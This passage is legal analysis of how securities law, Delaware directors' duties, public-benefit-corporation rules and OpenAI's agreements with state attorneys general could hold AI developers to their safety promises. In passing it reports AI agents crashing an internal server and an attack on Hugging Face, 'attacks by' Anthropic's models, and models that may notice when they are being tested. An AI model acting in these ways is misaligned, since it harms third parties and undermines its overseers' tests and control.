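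The 1995 law's protection for forecasts excludes initial offerings. The usual explanation is that a newly listed company has no public record against which investors can judge its predictions. Courts can still decide that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading investors. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected claims by people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also explained in detail why it might not.

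### Beliefs about safety

Developers often describe their safety judgments as beliefs. In the leading case on such statements, *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from those drug makers.

The Supreme Court held that a statement of belief is false if the speaker does not hold the belief or if the statement includes a false claim of fact. For example, "We believe our model is safe because our filters block 99% of dangerous requests" would be false if the filters blocked only 80%, even if the company sincerely believed the model was safe.

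An honest statement of belief can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that belief. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a model is below its danger threshold could mislead investors if it leaves out that it has not finished the tests for that threshold, or that its biologists unanimously disagreed. It would not have to report every objection, because the court noted that investors do not expect a company's staff to agree about everything. A single junior employee's doubts might not matter.

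Anthropic's warnings about its tests help protect it from liability, because an investor who has read that models may notice when they are being tested should not assume that a good result proves a model is safe. But the warnings would not excuse Anthropic for leaving out a test that a model had failed, if the result was material.

Some stated beliefs are too general to test, such as Anthropic's statement, quoted by Boston 25 News, that "frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". To prove it false, an investor would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it, and even then it would give investors little information about Anthropic's products.

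### When "may" is misleading

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Google fixed the flaw but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that the company's risks had not materially changed since an earlier report, which had warned that privacy problems could damage its business.

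In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states held that this could mislead investors. Alphabet pointed out that it had already fixed the flaw, but the court thought investors could still care about what had happened and what it might cost the company. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court ruled against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the harm to its business had not yet occurred. The court held that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could mislead investors, even if the misuse had not yet hurt the business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the case.

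Both cases arose under Rule 10b-5, but investors made a similar argument under Section 11 over Facebook's 2012 public offering. Facebook warned in its prospectus that users' move to mobile phones might hurt revenue. Investors alleged that the move had already led Facebook to lower its internal forecasts. A federal judge in New York let the case proceed, and Facebook settled for $35 million in 2018.

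A federal appeals court covering Michigan and nearby states took a different view in a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, which owns KFC. It reasoned that investors can learn little from a warning about future harm about how safe a company's operations are now. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so investors who sued it in a federal court there would benefit from the Alphabet and Facebook rulings.

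Suppose a developer warns that its monitoring "may fail", but it discovered two weeks before the offering that its monitoring had been off for a month. The warning would probably be misleading if the failure was important enough to affect investors' decisions. A five-minute interruption would hardly change anyone's view of the company, so omitting it probably wouldn't make the warning misleading. The developer could have avoided the problem by writing that its monitoring "has failed in the past and may fail again" and describing the month-long failure.

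Anthropic did roughly this when it described the attacks by its models and the misuse of Claude Code. But disclosing those incidents would not protect the company if it had hidden a different kind of failure, such as the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic also stated that it found no evidence of the models trying to evade oversight, which implies that it looked properly. If nobody had examined the relevant logs, the statement could mislead investors even if literally true.

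In October, Anthropic warned that AI's contribution to its research could lead to progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In its November amendment, before the sale, it disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If it had reached that conclusion but left the October text unchanged, buyers could have argued that it had described an existing situation as a future risk.

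A short, accurate account of a broken safety policy would protect a company better than 90 pages of risks that did not mention it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted only about 38 of 277 pages to risks when it went public in June 2026, less than half as many as Anthropic. A company like SpaceX would take a particular risk by stating in a prospectus that xAI had complied with its safety framework, because investors could point to the coding model that xAI released in 2025 despite its score on the MASK test.

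### Which shares qualify

Buyers can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. Tracing is easy for someone who bought from an underwriter at $83, but much harder for someone who bought on Nasdaq after other shares had entered the market.

The software company Slack listed its shares in 2019 without a conventional offering, so registered and unregistered shares went on sale at the same time. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors suing under Section 11 of the Securities Act must show that their shares were issued under the registration statement they say was misleading. Even a very high probability that they were may not be enough. In 2005 a federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected a claim by investors in the technology company pcOrder.com, although more than 99% of the shares on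 the market when one of them bought had come from the offering.

Companies usually stop existing shareholders from selling for several months after an offering, which makes it easier to trace shares to the offering. Anthropic restricted most holders for up to 180 days and the founders for up to a year. But The Tech Portal reports that holders could sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier, and that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The shares eligible for early sale are more than three times the number sold in the offering. Even someone who bought through an ordinary broker in the first week might be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

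### What a claim might be worth

Suppose a developer sells 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which matches Anthropic's offering if Anthropic's underwriters took all the extra shares. The developer states in its prospectus that it is maintaining its safeguards against biological weapons, as its policy requires, but it has in fact weakened them to make its model faster. Six months later a newspaper reveals this, and the share price falls from $95 to $60.

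Under Section 11, buyers who still hold their shares can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. If the offering price was $83 and the shares are worth $60 at that time, someone who bought at $83 could claim $23, and so could someone who paid $111.50, despite having lost $51.50. If the price had instead fallen from $120 to $85, neither could claim anything under Section 11, although Rule 10b-5 might help them if they could prove scienter.

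The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the loss, such as a general fall in technology shares. The table assumes that every buyer paid at least $83 and still holds the shares.

| Situation | Claim per share | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares become worthless | $83 | 1.127 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Price falls to $60 | $23 | 1.127 billion | $25.9 billion |
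| Other causes explain $8 of the loss | $15 | 1.127 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Buyers can also trace only 40% of the shares | $15 | 451 million | $6.8 billion |

Even the smallest of these figures is thousands of times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Underwriters have a lower cap on their liability, normally the total price of the shares each one underwrote. Investors must sue within one year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the misstatement, and within three years of the offering.

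Buyers of Anthropic's shares could not have used this method to claim damages in early December, because the share price was well above the offering price. The shares traded at about $121 on December 3, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*.

### When a company follows its policy

Investors may also lose money because a developer keeps its safety promises. If the developer holds back a model for three months to finish its tests, a rival could win its customers. Shareholders might then complain that the prospectus exaggerated how quickly the company could release products.

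Anthropic has protected itself fairly well against this complaint. It warned that its mission could hurt its finances and that it might have to withdraw or retrain models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it also reserves the right to pause development. An investor would struggle to argue that a cautious decision was a complete surprise.

Anthropic provided an example on November 30, 11 days after trading began, when Amodei announced the delay to its next model. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The shares rose that day from $91.88 to $106.45, though other news, including their addition to a major stock index, may explain the rise.

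If the shares had instead fallen below $83, investors would have wanted to know when Anthropic decided on the delay. thezvi took the registration statement to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. A decision made after the offering would not make that claim false under Section 11, which concerns what was true when the registration statement took effect. But if Anthropic had already decided on the delay by November 18, a general warning that safety might affect its schedule would have the same problem as Alphabet's warning about privacy. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had decided by then.

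On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take all the time it needed to be confident in its systems' safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise came too late for people who had bought shares at $83 the night before to take it into account. People who bought afterwards might have a claim under Rule 10b-5 if Anthropic did not mean it.

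### Buyers of private shares

Sections 11 and 12(a)(2) do not protect people who buy shares privately. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited Section 12(a)(2) to public offerings. Six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering. To sue, they would have to rely on Rule 10b-5, state law or the promises in their purchase agreements, even if they had read the same prospectus as investors in the public offering.

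Large private investors can negotiate for better protection. An investor in OpenAI, which does not plan to go public until 2027, could ask it to guarantee that it has followed its Preparedness Framework and to list any exceptions. If the guarantee proved false, the investor could sue for breach of contract without proving that OpenAI knew it was false. California law also lets buyers sue a seller over misleading statements without proving that they relied on them, though the seller has a defence if it took reasonable care.

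Someone who buys OpenAI shares from an employee is in a weaker position, because the employee may have made no statements about safety and the company was not the seller. The buyer could sue OpenAI for fraud over its public statements but would have to prove reliance.

The SEC's fraud rules apply to private companies. In 2018 the agency accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do. Theranos settled without admitting the allegations. A private AI developer that showed investors false safety results could face a similar case.

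## Directors' duties and charitable missions: Boeing and OpenAI

In a derivative suit, a shareholder asks the directors to repay the company for losses they let it suffer, whereas an investor who sues over a misleading prospectus wants their own money back. The shareholder does not have to show that the company misled anyone. The closest precedent for a board that neglects safety is a case against the directors of Boeing.

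### Boeing's board and the duty of oversight

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, and shareholders sued the directors in Delaware. Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI are all organised under Delaware law.

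The shareholders relied on the duty of oversight, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of bribing doctors for referrals. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law. Delaware's supreme court later held that directors break this duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it produces. Carelessness does not break the duty, and most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it, so shareholders have to show bad faith.

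For two decades such claims almost always failed. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its ice cream had killed three people and forced it to recall all its products. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals and underwent government inspections. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because neither showed that the directors themselves had monitored food safety, which it called "mission critical" for such a company. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, courts have since applied the same principles to a drug company and a car parts maker.

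Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery found much the same gap at Boeing in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers had no standing instruction to report safety problems to the directors, and they chose what to tell the board, often about production schedules and costs. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the plaintiffs also claimed that the directors ignored warnings after the first crash, of a Lion Air plane. The directors allegedly treated it as a public relations problem and put off any investigation of their own.

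Zurn also relied partly on the directors' statements to the press in deciding whether they had acted in bad faith. The lead director had said that the board met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the aircraft, but the shareholders alleged that neither was true. Zurn inferred from this that the directors knew what they should have been doing. An AI company's directors would face the same inference if they publicly praised their close supervision of safety but the board's minutes showed none.

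A claim against directors belongs to the company, so shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring it. They can skip this step if at least half the directors could not judge the request impartially. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains that the Boeing shareholders could skip it because most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim over the terms on which the board had let the chief executive retire.

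The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, and Zurn approved the agreement in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The directors did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### When an AI company's board ignores its safety framework

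Suppose an AI developer's board adopts a safety framework, sets up a safety committee and asks for quarterly reports. One report states that the company released three models without tests that the framework required, and the directors take no action.

Shareholders could claim that this board ignored the reports it received, though not that it lacked a reporting system. They would cite a 2019 case about Clovis Oncology, which was testing a lung cancer drug. Its directors allegedly did nothing after receiving reports showing that the company was counting unconfirmed results, contrary to the trial's protocol. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed.

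The directors would have a good defence if they had questioned the managers and told them to finish the tests, even if the managers then tested badly. Courts ask whether directors tried, and are very reluctant to judge how well they did.

Shareholders can demand some company documents before they sue, and in the Boeing case those documents supplied much of the evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore stresses that directors should keep records of their safety work that they can produce later. In 2025 Delaware limited this right mainly to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. Shareholders can still demand a quarterly safety report to the directors, but emails between engineers are now much harder to obtain before suing.

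It is less clear whether the duty of oversight covers a voluntary policy. Boeing and Blue Bell worked in industries with extensive safety law. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its product and used it to break into customers' systems, including those of government agencies. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board's own committee had not reported to it on cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. It accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any law or otherwise acted in bad faith.

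Before 2026, an AI developer that departed from its framework would have had a similar defence. SB 53 weakens that defence, because directors who knowingly let a large developer break its framework under the act are letting it break the law. Delaware courts treat this as disloyalty even when the lawbreaking is profitable. The Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in a 2011 ruling on Massey Energy, a mining company whose investors sued over its accident rates.

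A board therefore cannot safely decide to break SB 53 to release a model early and pay the penalty, which is at most $1 million. The act's quarterly reports to directors would also help shareholders prove what the board knew. But this kind of liability requires the directors to know that the conduct is a breach. If OpenAI's lawyers told its board that the misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the directors believed them, they did not knowingly break the law even if the lawyers were wrong.

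Proving a loss could also be difficult. If an illegal early release earned a developer $50 million and cost it a $1 million penalty, the directors would argue that the company gained $49 million and they had no loss to repay. Shareholders also seldom sue over a skipped test that hurt nobody. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place *Boeing* in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma".

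Directors are much better protected when they openly decide to depart from a voluntary policy. For example, if an outside biological test would delay a release by two months, the directors might hear from the safety team, conclude that the company's own tests are good enough, record their reasons and publish the change. Delaware's business judgment rule protects a decision that informed and disinterested directors make in good faith, even if it turns out terribly. Anthropic's board approved the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and a shareholder who sued over it would almost certainly lose.

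That protection would weaken if the directors kept the decision secret. A developer that keeps advertising a test it has dropped may be deceiving consumers. Directors who know this are again letting the company break the law, even though the policy itself was voluntary.

Senior staff may also owe a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for warning signs within their own area and report them upwards. A head of safety who hid failed tests from the board could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

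### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and the business that OpenAI's nonprofit controls are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interests. In 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defence to preserve the site's community spirit. The court held that directors may not defend a business strategy that openly refuses to maximise the company's value for shareholders.

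PBC directors have more freedom. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board could decide that the risk to the public justified a costly delay, and shareholders would have little basis for objecting that it had considered that risk.

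The section is much less useful to someone who thinks a board has been reckless. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that considered a safety report and then chose to release the model would normally meet this test. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not in itself bad faith or disloyalty, which makes it difficult to obtain damages from a director.

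Few people can sue over the balancing duty. Under Section 367, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's early December share price of about $121, an investor would need around 16,500 shares. OpenAI is unlisted and was worth $852 billion at the time of its trial against Elon Musk, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion. Microsoft, with about 27%, could bring such a claim, as could OpenAI's nonprofit, but an engineer with a few million dollars in shares could not.

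The minimum applies only to claims about balancing. A shareholder with a single share can bring an oversight claim like the one against Boeing, provided they owned it when the directors did wrong. Employees and early investors who already held Anthropic shares in spring 2026 could bring a derivative suit over a decision the board made then, but people who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering could not.

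The people whom the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue. Under Section 365, their interest in that benefit does not mean directors owe them a duty. If an AI company's charter promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, members of the public could not sue to enforce that promise. Legislators had a practical reason for this, since a board that had to answer in court to everyone it affected could hardly make a decision. But it leaves enforcement to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that harms the public.

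### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

At most listed companies, shareholders who distrust the board can also vote it out, but Anthropic's public shareholders cannot. According to thezvi's close reading of the registration statement, the founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single Class F share, and that percentage will not shrink however many Class A shares the company sells to the public. Some large investors, including Google and Amazon, hold Class N shares, which have no vote until someone else buys them.

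The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which have no financial value and little use except to elect directors, who are due to form a majority of the board. The founders can still overrule the Trust if employees support them, because employees hold Class E shares that let them vote on special matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The founders' special share will eventually expire, which would give the Trust much more power. thezvi thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance, but not to AI safety.

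If Anthropic broke its safety policy, the Trust could replace the directors it had chosen, unless the founders and employees stopped it. The Trust might not be able to sue over the balancing duty, because its Class T shares have little or no market value and probably make up far less than 2% of all shares.

The Trust could even make a derivative suit harder to bring, because a director chosen by an independent trust, rather than by the founders whose conduct is in question, looks impartial. The shareholders would have to show that the Trust's directors had ignored the reports, as Boeing's directors allegedly did.

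The public cannot hold the Trust itself to account either. Lawyers who helped design it explained in 2023 that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Anyone else who believed that the trustees had neglected safety would have to persuade the company or such shareholders to act.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the law of charitable trusts, money given for a charitable purpose must serve that purpose, and the people who manage it can be liable if they divert it. Since the beneficiaries are usually too numerous to sue, the state attorney general enforces these duties for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according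 to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. OpenAI denied the claims. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, and one estimated that it had generated about $200 billion for the nonprofit.

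On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI had created its for-profit company in 2019 and taken Microsoft's first investment the same year.

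The verdict left the most important questions undecided: whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and whether Microsoft had helped. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal update in Chinese, the form told jurors not to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust once they found that the claim was late. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". That understates the importance of a rule that stops people from waiting years to challenge decisions they knew about, but he is right that the court did not clear OpenAI.

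Musk announced that he would appeal, but his antitrust and false advertising claims are still pending, and a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case has ended. The next day he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. According to a Mondaq update some months later, she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. A mediator is trying to settle the entire dispute. Headlines that summer about a Ninth Circuit appeal referred to a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

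The case was about money and corporate structure, not safety tests. It still matters to anyone who objects to an AI developer's change of course, because a public announcement can start the time limit for suing. A donor who thinks a nonprofit laboratory has abandoned its safety mission could lose the right to sue by waiting to see what happens.

State law gives California's attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, compared with three for Musk's main claim. He could in principle still ask a court to decide some of the questions the jury never reached, although OpenAI would point out that he reviewed its structure in 2025 and chose not to object.

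### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the plan. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025 and proposed instead that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation (PBC). In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the new plan in return for commitments from OpenAI. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the Foundation's stake, about 26% of the company, was then worth $130 billion.

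The fuller of the two documents is the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. Its main safety terms are these:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety.
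- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, and receives all the safety information that the PBC's directors do.
- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
- Senior PBC staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the PBC will report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

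Delaware obtained very similar terms and also monitors the company every quarter, according to Delaware Public Media (2025).

The first term goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, whereas OpenAI's charter requires them to ignore those financial interests whenever safety is at stake. OpenAI relies on another part of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a charter to change how a board manages the company. An investor might argue that a charter cannot remove the balancing requirement in Section 365. Nobody seems to have tested this argument, and a judge would have little sympathy for an investor who bought shares under that charter.

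Neither set of terms includes a promise to follow the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI would not automatically break the agreements by skipping a test that the framework required. The attorneys general would have to show that skipping the test violated one of the terms. They would have strong evidence if minutes showed that the PBC's directors approved a release without the test because a rival was about to take their customers, since the directors would have considered something other than the mission. If an engineer skipped the test without telling anyone, the term about directors would probably not apply.

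### Who can enforce them, and whether anyone has

Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum, and users, employees and rivals cannot sue under it. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can act under her state's terms and under her general power to supervise charities.

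Neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the agreements. Jennings has gone as far as issuing an investigative subpoena, which *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same incident two weeks later, but under consumer and nuisance law.

Some of Bonta's allegations would also support a claim under the memorandum. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and repeatedly put growth ahead of safety. If PBC directors knowingly put growth first, they broke the rule that they may consider only the mission. The Foundation signed the memorandum under its earlier name, and Bonta has already sued it in the court that the memorandum specifies, so he could ask to add the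 claim.

He may have left it out because he does not yet know who decided what. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings.

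The Boeing case suggests how an attorney general might use that silence. If the committee heard about the June warnings and did nothing, its members ignored a red flag. If it heard nothing, the attorney general would ask whether OpenAI had any rule requiring staff to report such incidents to the committee. The committee is responsible for the development of models as well as their release, so a system that sent it only finished models for approval would not have covered development. Jennings would also avoid most obstacles Boeing's shareholders faced, because she represents the charity's beneficiaries directly and can subpoena documents.

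There is also evidence that the committee works. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. A court would take this testimony seriously, since shareholders and regulators usually lose when a board can show it used its powers.

Critics are less satisfied. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) gives OpenAI poor marks for its first year under the memorandum and claims that the Foundation must staff and resource the committee properly. But the memorandum only obliges the PBC to give the Foundation the services that it "reasonably requires", and the Foundation's board decides what those are if the two disagree. If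 the committee never asked for staff, it would have trouble complaining about the lack of them.

OpenAI has met at least one term of the memorandum, which required the Foundation to have a second director who sits only on its board within a year. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. The other nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards, so they owe loyalty both to a charity and to a company with investors.

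### Why a signed agreement is easier to enforce than a published policy

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in exchange for the memorandum, whereas the public gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for its published safety policies. To enforce the memorandum, he would only have to show what OpenAI agreed to do and that it did not do it, without proving reliance or a loss.

OpenAI also cannot rewrite the memorandum on its own, the way Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. By accepting a particular court, it avoided an argument about jurisdiction that could have taken years. When OpenAI wrote to Bonta in May 2025 to defend its plans (OpenAI, 2025), the scope of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied were both in dispute.

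The attorney general also has better access to evidence. OpenAI had to give Bonta a copy of the contract that defines the safety committee's right of approval. Outsiders have never seen the contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it.

OpenAI could argue that the timing of a product launch is a commercial matter, since the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues". It could also argue, less convincingly, that because the memorandum calls most of its terms "Representations", they describe the company's structure on the day of the deal and do not promise to keep it. That reading fits poorly with the words "It is therefore agreed" at the head of the list, and with terms about reports and meetings that could only happen later.

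The Foundation and OpenAI can also weaken some of the protections themselves. The Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give those shares up. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's powers, but it does not need his permission. It must also give him 21 days' notice of any change to the PBC's mission. He could use that time to go to court under his general powers over charities, which he expressly reserved.

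The memorandum sets no penalties either. If OpenAI broke it, a judge would probably order the company to comply, and OpenAI could be punished for contempt only if it then broke that order. The FTC's orders against Facebook were stronger in this respect, because each breach carried a fine from the start.

The greatest weakness is that enforcement depends on two elected officials. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to examine whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments and whether those commitments protect the charity well enough, but it cannot make him do so. California law allows the attorney general to let a private group sue over a charity in the state's name, under his supervision, but he can refuse.
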